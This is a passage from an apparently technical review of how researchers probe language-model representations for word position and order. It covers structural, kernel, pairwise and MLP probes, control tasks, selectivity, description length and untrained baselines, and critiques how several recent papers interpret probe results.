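Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, applied the method to surface position by fitting a probe on each of the 24 layers of BERT-large to predict the difference in position between two words. They scored each probe by Spearman correlation, which compares the ranks of the predicted and true distances. The correlation reached 0.979 at layer 4 and dropped considerably towards the last layers. The same kind of probe fitted to randomly generated trees reached only 0.22, even on its training data.

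They also measured how many dimensions the probe needed. Any matrix can be written as $B=UDV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal (they only rotate or reflect vectors) and $D$ only rescales entries. Since $U$ doesn't change distances, it drops out of the formula, and the probe only has to learn $V$ and the scaling factors in $D$. Many of these factors fell to zero during training. Of BERT-large's 1,024 dimensions, 98 were enough for a correlation of 0.979. Adding a penalty that favours zeros reduced this to 11 dimensions, with a correlation of 0.970.

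The high correlation doesn't show what shape the position code has. If positions lie on a straight line, the squared distance is $(i-j)^2$ instead of $|i-j|$, but the ranks are the same, so the Spearman correlation is 1. For the squared distance to equal $|i-j|$ exactly, each step from one position to the next must be at right angles to all the others, so a 50-word sentence would need 49 dimensions. Comparing the predicted values with the true distances would help distinguish these cases.

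Pairing also wasn't necessary in this experiment. A probe that predicted each word's index from the squared length of its own transformed vector had a correlation of 0.983. A learned distance is more useful when positions have an unknown offset, since the offset cancels in $h_i-h_j$. The distance can't show which token comes first, because $d_B(h_i,h_j)=d_B(h_j,h_i)$. Even a complete table of exact distances between a sentence's tokens determines their order only up to reversal.

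Surface distance can also be a rival explanation when the probe's target is grammar, because words close together in the tree are often close together in the sentence. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, addressed this with structural probes of 13 language models. They compared questions such as "What did she see him eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" The embedded subject and verb are adjacent in both and have the same tree distance, yet the learned distance was smaller in the second type at most layers of every model. Surface distance can't explain this difference. It could explain the larger distance they found in "What did she expect him to eat?", where "to" separates the two words, so the first comparison is more informative.

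### A kernel version of the structural probe

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, asked whether BERT encodes syntactic distance nonlinearly. They kept the fitted matrix $B$ but replaced the ordinary distance with one based on a kernel. For the Gaussian kernel, also called the RBF kernel, this is

$$d_{\mathrm{RBF}}(h_i,h_j)^2 = 2-2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

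This version has no more parameters than the linear one. In all six languages tested, it recovered a larger share of the correct links in the syntactic trees, up from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. White and colleagues conclude that multilingual BERT encodes at least part of the syntactic information nonlinearly.

The result doesn't establish this. For a given $B$, the Gaussian distance always increases with the ordinary one, so both rank all pairs of words in the same order. The tree-building algorithm joins the closest words first, so it depends only on this order, as does the Spearman correlation. A linear structural probe with the same $B$ would therefore produce the same trees. The gain must come from a better $B$ found in training, not from a relation that the linear probe can't express.

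The training objective can explain the gain. The squared Gaussian distance can't exceed 2, so its gradient almost vanishes for pairs that are far apart, and training concentrates on nearby words. White and colleagues offer this as the reason the Gaussian probe did less well on the Spearman correlation, which fell in English, Finnish and Korean.

Their polynomial kernel is a better test of nonlinearity because it can change the order of the distances. It recovered more links than the linear probe in English and Tamil but fewer in the other four languages.

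Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, report that they couldn't reproduce the original work because its paper didn't explain how to compute distances, although that paper does give the formula. They designed their own version, which transforms each vector separately before comparing them. This is a different function, so their work is not a replication. On the last layer of BERT, their probe recovered 69.7% of the links, compared with 66.7% for the linear probe. For BERT-large, the figures were 60.8% and 60.1%.

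White and colleagues also suggest that the Gaussian kernel works well because it resembles attention. If all the projected vectors have length 1, the kernel is proportional to the exponential of their dot product. But the kernel projects both tokens with the same matrix, whereas attention uses different ones for queries and keys, so only an attention score can depend on which token comes first.

### Multilayer perceptrons on pairs

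An MLP that receives both vectors can in principle learn any of the relations above. To predict relative order, an MLP needs the vectors themselves or their signed difference as input, because their entry-by-entry product and absolute difference stay the same when the tokens swap places.

An MLP may give inconsistent answers for the two orders of a pair. One can prevent this by running it on both orders and subtracting,

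$$g(h_i,h_j)=f(h_i,h_j)-f(h_j,h_i),$$

during both training and testing. The combined probe is always antisymmetric. Unlike a linear pairwise probe, it can also put A before B, B before C and C before A, as it must to read a circle.

Arthanari and colleagues compared several inputs to an MLP that predicted whether two words have a grammatical link. The best input joined the forward and backward states of both words with the difference between the words' sinusoidal position codes, and reached 95.4%. A longer input with products and absolute differences reached 95.2%, so these extra features don't seem necessary for an MLP.

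The choice of which states to pair mattered more. The MLP was right 93.6% of the time with the forward states of both words, but only 90.5% with the forward state of one and the backward state of the other. The gap grew from 2.3 points for words one or two places apart to 5.4 points for those more than twenty apart. Arthanari and colleagues found only a partial explanation.

Position may be part of the reason. A probe can get the distance between two words from the difference between their forward states, but doing so from a forward and a backward state also requires the sentence's length. Distance is useful in this task because most grammatical links are short, while the unlinked pairs were drawn at random from the whole sentence.

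### Word order from a sentence vector

The order of two words can also be stored outside the words' own vectors. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, studied networks that compress a whole sentence into one vector. Their probe received the sentence vector $s$ and the vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ of two words from the sentence, and predicted which word came first. Each word's vector was the same in every sentence, so the probe could get the order in a particular sentence only from $s$.

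The probe, an MLP with one hidden layer, was trained on 150,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested on 25,000. Each sentence supplied one random pair of words in both orders, so the baseline was 50%.

The probe had to be nonlinear. A linear probe on the three vectors has the form $a^\top s+b^\top w_1+c^\top w_2$ plus a constant. If its answer must reverse when the words swap places, the sentence term has to cancel, by the same argument as before. This leaves only a fixed score for each word, which doesn't depend on the sentence. The simplest probe that can use the sentence is bilinear, $s^\top M(w_1-w_2)$.

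With 1,000-entry vectors from an LSTM trained to reproduce its input sentence, the MLP was right 91% of the time. It still reached 70% with a plain average of the word vectors, which can't store word order, mostly because some words usually come before others. When Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector from the probe's input, accuracy fell by about 3 points for the averages but much more for the LSTM. When they shuffled the words of each sentence before computing its vector, accuracy fell to chance for the averages but dropped only slightly for the LSTM.

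### Similarity as a position signal

Zuo and colleagues tested whether the cosine similarity between two representations, which depends only on the angle between the vectors, reveals position in NoPE transformers. For each token, they took pairs of earlier tokens and checked whether the nearer one had the more similar vector. In small six-layer models trained on four tasks with digits, the nearer token was more similar about half the time for the input vectors, 96% to 98% of the time after the second layer, and 76% to 85% after the last.

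A simple model shows how similarity can carry position that neither vector contains alone. If the vector at position $t$ is the average of $t$ independent random vectors, then for $i<j$

$$\cos(h_i,h_j)\approx\sqrt{i/j}.$$

Layer normalisation removes position from each of these vectors but doesn't change the angle $\theta$ between them. This angle gives the ratio of the two tokens' positions, but not which token comes first. If we know that one vector comes from the last of 32 tokens, the other token's position is about $32\cos^2\theta$. For vectors with 768 entries, this estimate is typically off by about 0.8 positions in the middle of the sequence.

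Zuo and colleagues used the same kind of reference token. They trained four-layer MLPs to predict a token's position in 32-token sequences from one of three inputs: the token's attention output vector, the variance of that vector's entries, or its cosine similarity to the vector at the last position. Cosine similarity gave the best predictions in almost every layer, in both trained and untrained models. From the second layer of trained models onward, variance did worse than the full vector.

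The comparison favours similarity in one respect. The training sequences contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test sequences only 0 to 4. This prevents the probe from memorising sequences, but the full vectors in the test then come from digits absent from training. A single similarity value probably changes much less between the two sets.

Measurements by Zuo and colleagues show that untrained models contain information about absolute position, although the researchers infer the opposite from the poor result with full vectors. In these models, the variance of a vector's entries was enough on its own to put tokens in the right order 90% to 99% of the time after the first and later layers. The probe on the full vector therefore failed to extract information that was there.

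### Comparing pairwise accuracy with R²

A pairwise accuracy often looks higher than an $R^2$ from the same representations, even if both measure the same information. Suppose a probe reads each of 20 positions with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. A regression on this reading has

$$R^2=\frac{33.25}{33.25+\sigma^2},$$

and the probability of putting two tokens $k$ places apart in the right order is

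$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{k}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over all pairs gives the following conversion.

| $R^2$ for position | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 61% | 52% |
| 0.30 | 70% | 53% |
| 0.57 | 79% | 56% |
| 0.90 | 92% | 64% |

The same reading of the same vectors can thus give an $R^2$ of 0.57 and a pairwise accuracy of 79%, so these two scores are not evidence that the network represents relative order better than absolute position. A pairwise accuracy of 61% corresponds to an $R^2$ of only 0.10.

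For a quick conversion without a table, one can use

$$\text{accuracy}\approx\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt{R^2}.$$

This formula is exact if positions and noise are both normally distributed. For 20 equally common positions it is slightly too low, giving 77% instead of 79% for an $R^2$ of 0.57.

The conversion also assumes that the two tokens' errors are independent. In the random-offset example, an $R^2$ of 0.002 converts to a pairwise accuracy of about 51%, but the actual accuracy is 100% because both tokens share the same offset. A pairwise accuracy far above the converted value therefore suggests that the tokens of a sentence share errors.

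A more direct test, which avoids the conversion, is to rank the tokens of each test sentence by the single-token probe's predictions and compute the ranking's pairwise accuracy on the same pairs. If a linear pairwise probe does better, its direction is better for comparing tokens within a sentence. If only a bilinear or MLP probe does better, the order may depend on a relation that no single linear score captures.

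### Choosing and scoring pairs

The two tokens should normally come from the same sentence or text, since an offset cancels only if both tokens share it. The data should include both orders of every pair, because if the earlier token always came first in the probe's input, the probe could be right every time by always giving the same answer.

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tokens. A 20-token sentence has 190 pairs and a 50-token sentence has 1,225, so long sentences dominate a sample of all pairs. One remedy is to draw the same number of pairs from each sentence. Another, used in training structural probes, is to divide each sentence's loss by the square of its length.

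Pair distances are also unevenly distributed. Neighbours make up 10% of all pairs in a 20-token sentence but only 0.2% in a 1,024-token text. Training on equal numbers of pairs from several ranges of distance, such as 1, 2–3 and 4–7, prevents the distant pairs from determining the fit. Accuracy can be reported for the same ranges.

Some pairwise probes predict whether two tokens are related. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019) distinguishes this task from identifying the relation between two tokens already known to be related. The equivalent task for position is predicting whether two tokens are neighbours. If the negative examples are random pairs, most of them are far apart, and very rough information about distance is enough to tell them from neighbours. Using negative pairs that are two or three places apart makes the test stricter.

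All pairs from a sentence must go into the same set, either training or test. If a researcher randomly assigned 80% of the pairs to training and 20% to testing, nearly every token in a test pair would also appear in training pairs. An MLP could then memorize those tokens' positions and order them correctly without finding a positional code that works on new sentences.

Pairs that share a sentence also aren't independent measurements. The 190 pairs in a 20-token sentence involve only 20 vectors, so treating them as 190 separate results makes the uncertainty look too small. Arthanari and colleagues resampled individual pairs to compute their confidence intervals, which are therefore probably too narrow. Chen and Chin used 3,000 sentences built from 1,000 sets of shared words, and treated each set as one unit when computing standard errors. For order probes, the equivalent is to resample whole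 sentences, or whole documents if several sentences come from the same document.

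## Checking that the score comes from the representation

A high probe score on new text shows that the representations contain something that predicts position, but not that the network has learned to track position. Position may be predictable from the words themselves, a flexible probe may compute position from other information, or the architecture may produce a positional signal before any training.

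### Words that reveal their position

English sentences usually begin with a capital letter and end with a full stop. Suppose that every sentence in a dataset has 20 tokens, that only the first token is capitalised and that only the last is a full stop. A linear regression on these two features predicts place 1 for capitalised tokens, place 20 for full stops and 10.5 for all others. Its $R^2$ is

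$$\frac{2\times 9.5^2/20}{33.25} = 0.27.$$

A classifier with the same two features is right 15% of the time instead of 5%, and a ranking based on them orders 60% of pairs correctly. A probe could therefore get these scores from representations that contain only the current word.

The current word is easy to read from most representations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) used linear classifiers to predict a word's dictionary form from its representation in 25 language models. Accuracy was between 0.8 and 1.0 in the first layers and fell with depth, in one model from 0.9 to 0.3. Word cues are therefore most likely to help a position probe in early layers, and if the probe's score falls with depth, part of the drop may come from the loss of these cues.

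The simplest check is to train the same kind of probe on the token's identity alone, for instance on its input vector before the network adds any position vector. Attention also mixes nearby words into a representation, so a stricter baseline includes the neighbouring tokens. A pairwise baseline needs the identities of both words, because many pairs usually appear in the same order, as in the experiment of Adi and colleagues.

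Pimentel and colleagues express this comparison in bits. They define the gain of a representation $R$ over a baseline $c(R)$, here the word $W$, as

$$I(T;R)-I(T;W) = H(T\mid W)-H(T\mid R).$$

Researchers can estimate how much information about position the representation adds beyond the word itself by subtracting the cross-entropy of a probe on the representation from that of a probe on the word alone. If the word-only probe reduces the uncertainty about position from 4 bits to 3.6 and the representation probe reduces it to 2.9, the representation adds an estimated 0.7 bits. The estimate can be negative if the representation probe fits poorly. For parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues found that BERT improved on a word-only baseline in only five of eleven languages.

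Another way to build the baseline is to keep the representations and shuffle the position labels among occurrences of the same word. Each word keeps its typical positions, but the labels no longer match the actual positions of individual occurrences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar shuffle to rule out position as the shortcut. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning can recover the right answer when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

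### Removing the cues from the data

A researcher can also use sequences of randomly drawn words, in which every word is equally likely at every position. A low score on such text could mean that the original probe relied on word cues, but it could also mean that the network's position code is weaker in unnatural text. A probe trained on random words that also works on natural text is more informative, because it can't have learned word cues.

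In a similar test on natural text, the researcher puts the same passage after introductions of several lengths and records the probe's predictions for the same words. If the prediction depends on the token's index, it should rise by one for every token added before the passage, but if it depends only on the word, it should stay the same.

When a probe predicts relative order, each pair of words should appear in both orders equally often in the texts. Presenting every pair to the probe in both orders isn't enough, because the probe can still learn that "of" usually comes before "the".

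Accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't show which cue a probe uses. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, trained linear probes to distinguish surgeons' biographies from nurses', using data in which 90% of the examples had the gender more common in that occupation. For one model, 65 of the 70 standard probes were statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best one, yet changing only the gender in a biography shifted their scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two occupations' scores. This systematic shift mostly disappeared with balanced training data.

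Klein also tested probes on examples where the two attributes conflict. Choosing the probe that was most accurate on these examples usually reduced reliance on the unwanted attribute, and it lowered AUROC by an average of at most 0.012. For a position probe, suitable examples are capitalised names late in a sentence and lower-case words at the start.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Even without word cues in the data, a flexible probe may learn a complicated rule that isn't easily available in the network's representations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this capacity with arbitrary labels. The main task was to predict a word's part of speech from ELMo representations. For the control task, each word was randomly given one of 45 labels and kept it wherever it appeared. A probe can predict these labels on new sentences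 only by recognising each word and memorising its label. New random labels for every token would not test this, because nothing learned in training would carry over.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
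| The same MLP with 40% dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains only 0.1 points on the real task but more than 21 on the control, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo makes parts of speech easily available. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, doesn't raise selectivity, but reducing the hidden layer to ten units does, with almost no loss of accuracy. Hewitt and Liang also had some success with weight penalties and smaller training sets.

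The control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective, probably because words are easier to recognise in the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task of this kind. That score would make it the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether random labels isolate the probe's own contribution.

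Hewitt and Liang's second control task involves position and shows the problem. The probe had to link each word to a word in the same sentence. A random rule for each word determined whether the correct answer was the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. An MLP got 93.0% right. To score that high, the probe must memorise the rules and also recognise which vectors belong to the first and last words. ELMo may store those positions, or the probe may recognise the capital letter and the full stop.

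### Adapting control tasks to position

Hewitt and Liang's first control task doesn't transfer well to position. If a representation stores both the word and its index perfectly, a probe could score 100% on position and, for words seen in training, 100% on random labels attached to words. Selectivity would then be zero even though the position code is real. A probe could plausibly score well on part of speech by memorising words, because a word's part of speech is nearly the same everywhere. Since a word's position varies, the word-only baseline is a better guide to how much memorised words can contribute to a position score.

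Giving each position a random label by shuffling the position numbers only renames the classes of a classifier with one class per position, so accuracy stays the same and selectivity is again zero. The shuffle is more useful for regression. If the positions lie on a straight line, a linear regression can no longer predict the shuffled numbers, but a large enough MLP can still learn which number belongs to each point. If the linear regression can also predict the shuffled numbers, the positions probably have linearly independent vectors, and its $R^2$ on the original numbers doesn't show that the positions lie on a line.

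Random labels are a weak control, because a probe can only score at chance on them. In the example with capital letters and full stops, a classifier would beat such a control by 10 percentage points even if the representation contained no position code. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That inference is safe only if the control preserves the shortcut the researcher wants to rule out.

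### The strongest probe and the cheapest code

Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should choose the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on new text, however complex it is, because a better probe tightens the lower bound on the information in the vector. They see no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a representation that encodes the answer.

This argument is right if the question is whether positional information is present. Selectivity is still useful, because it concerns how easily a probe can extract that information. A word-only baseline is also still needed, since even a perfect probe may be using the words. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that changing the labels, as Hewitt and Liang do, is equivalent to changing the representations, as Pimentel and colleagues do, if the control is randomised.

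Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine the quality of a probe's predictions with the effort needed to learn them. They measure how many bits it takes to send all the labels to someone who already has the representations. One way to calculate this is to send the labels in blocks. The first block of $n_1$ labels uses a fixed code with $\log_2 K$ bits per label, where $K$ is the number of classes. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block:

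$$L = n_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i\ge1}\;\sum_{n=n_i+1}^{n_{i+1}}\log_2 q_i(p_n\mid h_n),$$

where $q_i$ is the probe trained on the first $n_i$ tokens. A code that is easy to learn soon makes the labels cheap to send.

Suppose two networks each provide 16,000 tokens, with positions in sixteen bins. The researcher sends the first 1,000 labels at 4 bits each, then trains a probe after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 labels, each time using it to encode the labels up to the next training point. On the first network, the successive probes encode labels at 1.0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 bits each. On the second, they use 3.5, 3.0, 2.0 and 0.5 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the totals are 12,200 bits for the first network and 25,500 for the second, compared with 64,000 without a probe, so position is much easier to learn from the first network.

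Voita and Titov argue that description length, unlike selectivity, doesn't require careful tuning of the probe. They tested it with an MLP at its default settings, which Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. Probing for position still requires comparing the description length with that of a word-only probe, because word cues also shorten the code.

### Selectivity in a study of function vectors

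A recent experiment shows that a control can be useful but is easy to overinterpret. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that make a language model perform a task when added to its representations. The tasks included naming a country's capital, a word's first letter and an object's colour. For each of the 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models, Nadaf tested whether the right answer could be read from the model's representations without the function vector.

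The first decoder, the logit lens, applies the model's own output layer to an earlier representation. It recovered the answer in 61 cases. A second decoder, which first rescales and shifts each entry of the representation, recovered it in one more case. An MLP probe recovered it in another five, and none of the three recovered it in the remaining five.

To pass, the MLP had to place the right answer among its ten highest-scoring tokens at least 10% of the time, and score at least 5 points higher than a control, an identical probe trained on shuffled answers. The clearest success was reading the first letter of a word in one Gemma model, where the MLP scored 91.2%, the control 34.6% and the logit lens 8.1%.

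The gate reclassified six apparent successes as null results, all on object colour. The MLP scored 82–88% on this task across the six models, but the controls scored 88–99%. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could succeed by listing them all, whatever the object.

Rejecting those six successes was correct, but the gate doesn't show that the colours were missing. With about eight possible answers and ten guesses, the test can't distinguish a probe that reads the colour from one that has only learned the list of possible answers. The logit lens read the colour in three of the same six cases, up to 72.9% of the time. The other three are among the five cases that no decoder could read. Nadaf treats those five as strong evidence that function vectors can work where no answer is decodable, but checking only the probe's first choice would have been a fairer test for colours.

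The small datasets also limited the MLP. Each task had 60 to 95 examples, and test inputs never appeared in training. For capitals in one Gemma model, the logit lens scored 93.3%. The MLP scored zero, probably because most of the test capitals had never appeared as training labels. The five cases that only the MLP could read don't establish a nonlinear code, since Nadaf didn't train an ordinary linear classifier on the same answers.

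### Position in untrained networks

A probe can also succeed because of the network's architecture. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* shows this with a 12-layer causal transformer that had random, frozen weights and no positional encoding. Its inputs were random vectors instead of words, which rules out lexical cues. An MLP probe predicted positions in sequences of 512 tokens better than always guessing the middle, and it did better with more layers. The causal mask makes this possible by causing the spread of the attention outputs to shrink at later positions.

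A good probe score on a trained NoPE model is therefore no evidence that training taught the model to encode position. Training may still make the encoding of position more accurate, easier for a linear probe to read, or more useful to later layers. The trained model may also depend on a signal that was present before training.

Untrained models with learned position vectors can have even higher baselines. Suppose that word vectors and position vectors both have 768 random entries of the same variance, and that the input to the first layer is their sum. A linear classifier can use the position vectors as its weights. The correct position then scores higher than any given wrong one by an average of about twelve standard deviations, so the classifier identifies all 512 positions almost without error before the model is trained.

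The opposite can happen with other properties. An MLP probe could read the board well from Othello-GPT's activations only after Othello-GPT had been trained. The untrained baseline should use the same architecture and the same kind of probe, with several random initialisations. If it scores close to 100%, description length or a smaller training set for the probe may still show a difference between the trained and untrained networks.

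The baseline also needs its own penalty on large weights. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, predicted object positions in images from the representations of the vision model DINOv3. With a fixed penalty, the $R^2$ was 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for an untrained one. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66. The untrained model's features vary much less, so the fixed penalty had shrunk the useful weights of its probe too far.

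### When width makes a curved code linear

Kutluozen and colleagues also show that a linear probe can succeed without a linear code. In a simulation, they drew pairs of numbers, converted each pair into 256 random cosine waves, and passed the result through a ReLU network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the original numbers with an $R^2$ close to 1. The probe succeeds because each random unit transforms the input differently, and a weighted sum of enough units can approximate any smooth function.

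A network's own nonlinear layers can make a curved position code linearly accessible, so linear probes are less likely to miss it. This can happen even when position is stored in the spread of the activations. If a ReLU unit's input is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, its average output is $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4s$. A linear probe can therefore detect a change in spread from the change in average output, unless layer normalisation has already removed the difference in spread.

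The theorem behind the simulation gives a sufficient width,

$$d \ge \frac{kK^2B^2}{\epsilon\,\delta},$$

where $k$ is the number of targets, $K$ limits the size of the features, $\epsilon$ is the allowed squared error and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The quantity $B$ is an upper limit on each target's norm, which is larger for functions that the random features can build only with large weights. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist. It doesn't say how much data a probe needs to find them.

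The code with two circles, with periods of 7 and 11 tokens, shows why position is harder to read from fast codes. Without noise, 77 random nonlinear features generally give the 77 positions linearly independent vectors, so a linear regression can predict position perfectly. But 61% of the variance of position lies in a wave that turns once over the whole sequence. With random cosine features whose weights have a standard deviation of 1, that wave accounts for only about 0.1% of the features' variance. If the original code made a single slow turn, the share would be about 78%. A penalty on large weights or a small training set can therefore prevent the regression from recovering position from the two-circle code, but is much less likely to do so with the slow code.

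Noise in the original code is a more basic obstacle because it affects every random feature. Extra width can average out noise that arises separately in each feature, but not this shared noise. To build the slow wave from the two circles, the probe must combine twice one angle with three times the other, which also multiplies their errors. If the errors in the two angles are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 radians, the squared correlation between this wave and its noiseless version is only 0.31, compared with 0.91 for a code with a single slow turn.

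Extra features also require more data. For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed features, fitting $d$ weights on $n$ examples multiplies the squared error from noise by about

$$1+\frac{d}{n-d-1}.$$

With 20,000 examples, 1,000 features increase that error by 5%, while 10,000 double it.

### Predicting the representation from position

Kutluozen and colleagues reverse the regression to tell a simple linear code from a wide nonlinear expansion. They predict the representation from the target and measure the share of the representation's total variance explained, the reverse $R^2$. In the simulation with 1,024 units, the ordinary $R^2$ was 1.000 for both random and trained networks, but the reverse $R^2$ was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.78 for a trained one. The reverse $R^2$ rose to 0.99 when training penalised large weights.

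The reverse score should be compared with its maximum possible value, because one number can explain at most one direction of the representation. For position alone, the maximum is the share of variance along the first principal component. If 768 uncorrelated entries vary equally and one of them stores position exactly, the reverse $R^2$ is 1/768, which is also the maximum. In language models, differences between words may take up most of the variance, so a low score doesn't rule out a clean position code in a direction with less variance.

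On DINOv3, the reverse test separated the trained model from the untrained one more sharply than the ordinary probe did. The trained model scored 0.18 on the reverse test and the untrained one 0.02. Results elsewhere were less consistent. On two of three standard image datasets, the target properties were easier to decode from the trained model than from the untrained one, but the trained model's reverse score was lower.

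Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that the test also gives low scores to curved codes. A position code that makes one full circle has a reverse $R^2$ of about 0.30, even if it contains only position. One remedy is to replace the position number with a separate indicator for each position, so that the regression predicts the average representation at every position. This raises the circle's score to 1.

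## Deciding what a failed probe shows

A probe can fail because the representation lacks positional information or because the probe can't read the information that's there. Several papers from 2026 draw conclusions about a network from low scores without ruling out the second explanation.

### A low score for absolute position

*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* concludes that an encoder with RoPE largely cannot represent absolute position. The evidence is an $R^2$ of 0.06 to 0.32 from ridge regressions fitted on 400 documents of 512 tokens and tested on another 100. The paper uses no nonlinear or pairwise probes.

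The same kind of regression had an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99 on the first three layers of the encoder with learned position vectors, so it would probably have found an equally clear linear code in the RoPE encoder if there were one. The RoPE encoder's vectors aren't generally hard to probe, and they clearly contain information about another kind of position. From the second layer to the fifth, a ridge regression predicted how far a token was through its sentence or line with an $R^2$ of 0.68 to 0.73, though some of this must come from words and punctuation, such as the full stop at the end. The low scores for the index are therefore good evidence against a strong linear code, but not against a curved one.

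The architecture is also a reason to expect a low score. RoPE makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, so adding the same number to every index doesn't change attention. The encoder has no causal mask from which to infer position, and predicting masked words may rarely require counting tokens.

This makes a hidden position code less likely, but doesn't rule one out. Inputs to encoders of this type normally start with a special marker, and a token's distance from the marker is its index. Suppose an attention head gives the marker a score of $a\sin(\theta i)$ for the token at position $i$ and gives all other tokens a score of 0, which RoPE allows. With 512 tokens, the marker's attention weight is

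$$\frac{e^{a\sin(\theta i)}}{e^{a\sin(\theta i)}+511}.$$

If $\theta$ corresponds to at most a quarter turn over the input and $a$ is positive, this weight rises with every position. The head can then write the weight into the token's vector.

Results from another encoder in the paper also suggest that the architecture doesn't force the probe's score down. This encoder has no causal mask or position vectors, only a learned number added to each attention score according to distance, yet its $R^2$ for absolute position reached 0.50 after the second layer. According to the paper's abstract, RoPE encodes this information only weakly, which fits the evidence better than the claim that the RoPE encoder can't represent it.

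The paper also concludes that the encoder with learned position vectors discards position in its last layer. The $R^2$ for position fell from 0.82 to 0.24 in that layer (the table gives 0.24, but the text gives 0.34). To find the cause, the researchers trained a version of their own encoder whose prediction step also read the entries reserved for position. The $R^2$ on those entries fell in the last layer too, so the training task probably causes the drop. But the last layer could still encode position in a different form rather than discard it, and an MLP probe on the last two layers would help distinguish these explanations.

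### A score three times chance

*Through the Bottleneck* studies a transformer that compresses each token's 512-entry representation to 128 entries, from which attention computes its values and part of its keys. The rest of each key bypasses the compression and receives RoPE. The paper concludes that the compressed vector discards position, because a linear classifier picked the correct one of sixteen position bins only 21.7% of the time.

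This score can't be a chance result. With 2,560 test tokens, it is about 32 standard errors above the 6.25% expected from guessing. Tokens from the same passage aren't independent, but even if the test set were equivalent to only 200 independent tokens, the score would be nine standard errors above chance. Across the eight layers the researchers measured, accuracy ranged from 13% to 22%, at least twice chance.

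One can also convert the accuracy into a minimum amount of information. For $K$ equally common bins and an error rate $e$, Fano's inequality gives

$$I(T;R)\ \ge\ \log_2 K-h(e)-e\log_2(K-1),$$

where $h(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. The compressed vector therefore carries at least 0.19 of the 4 bits needed to identify the bin, and the full representation, with an accuracy of 37.2%, at least 0.59 bits. Both are lower limits, so they don't show how much the compression loses.

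The compression also doesn't clearly affect position more than other information. After subtracting chance, the compressed vector kept half of the full representation's accuracy on position (15.5 points of 31). Accuracy on the identity of the next token fell from 40.1% to 19.7%, so the vector kept 49% of it even before subtracting a baseline. The paper doesn't conclude that the compressed vector discards information about the next token.

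Part of the drop may come from the smaller number of entries. Apart from a rescaling, the compressed vector is $Wx$, where $x$ is the full representation and $W$ a learned matrix with 128 rows. A linear probe with weights $v$ then computes

$$v^\top Wx=(W^\top v)^\top x,$$

which is also a linear probe on $x$, but one limited to 128 directions. A property spread over more directions would become harder to read under almost any compression of this size. A useful comparison would be to compress the same representations with random matrices of 128 rows. If the probe did equally well on those, the drop would be no evidence that training taught the model to remove position.

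The learned matrix also shrinks some directions much more than others. On average, 59 directions account for 99% of the sum of its squared singular values. If position is encoded in one of the remaining directions, a probe with a penalty on large weights may miss it. The paper acknowledges that linear probes can't rule out nonlinear codes, but describes the compressed vector as a representation of content only.

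### A score below chance

A probe that consistently scores below chance on a two-way choice has also found information, because reversing its answers would raise its score above chance. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) reports such scores for Greek word order. Greek marks grammatical roles with case endings, so a sentence such as "The teacher that the student likes is leaving" can put "the student" before or after "likes" without changing the meaning. The researchers gave language models 128 such sentences and trained logistic regressions to distinguish the usual order from the alternative.

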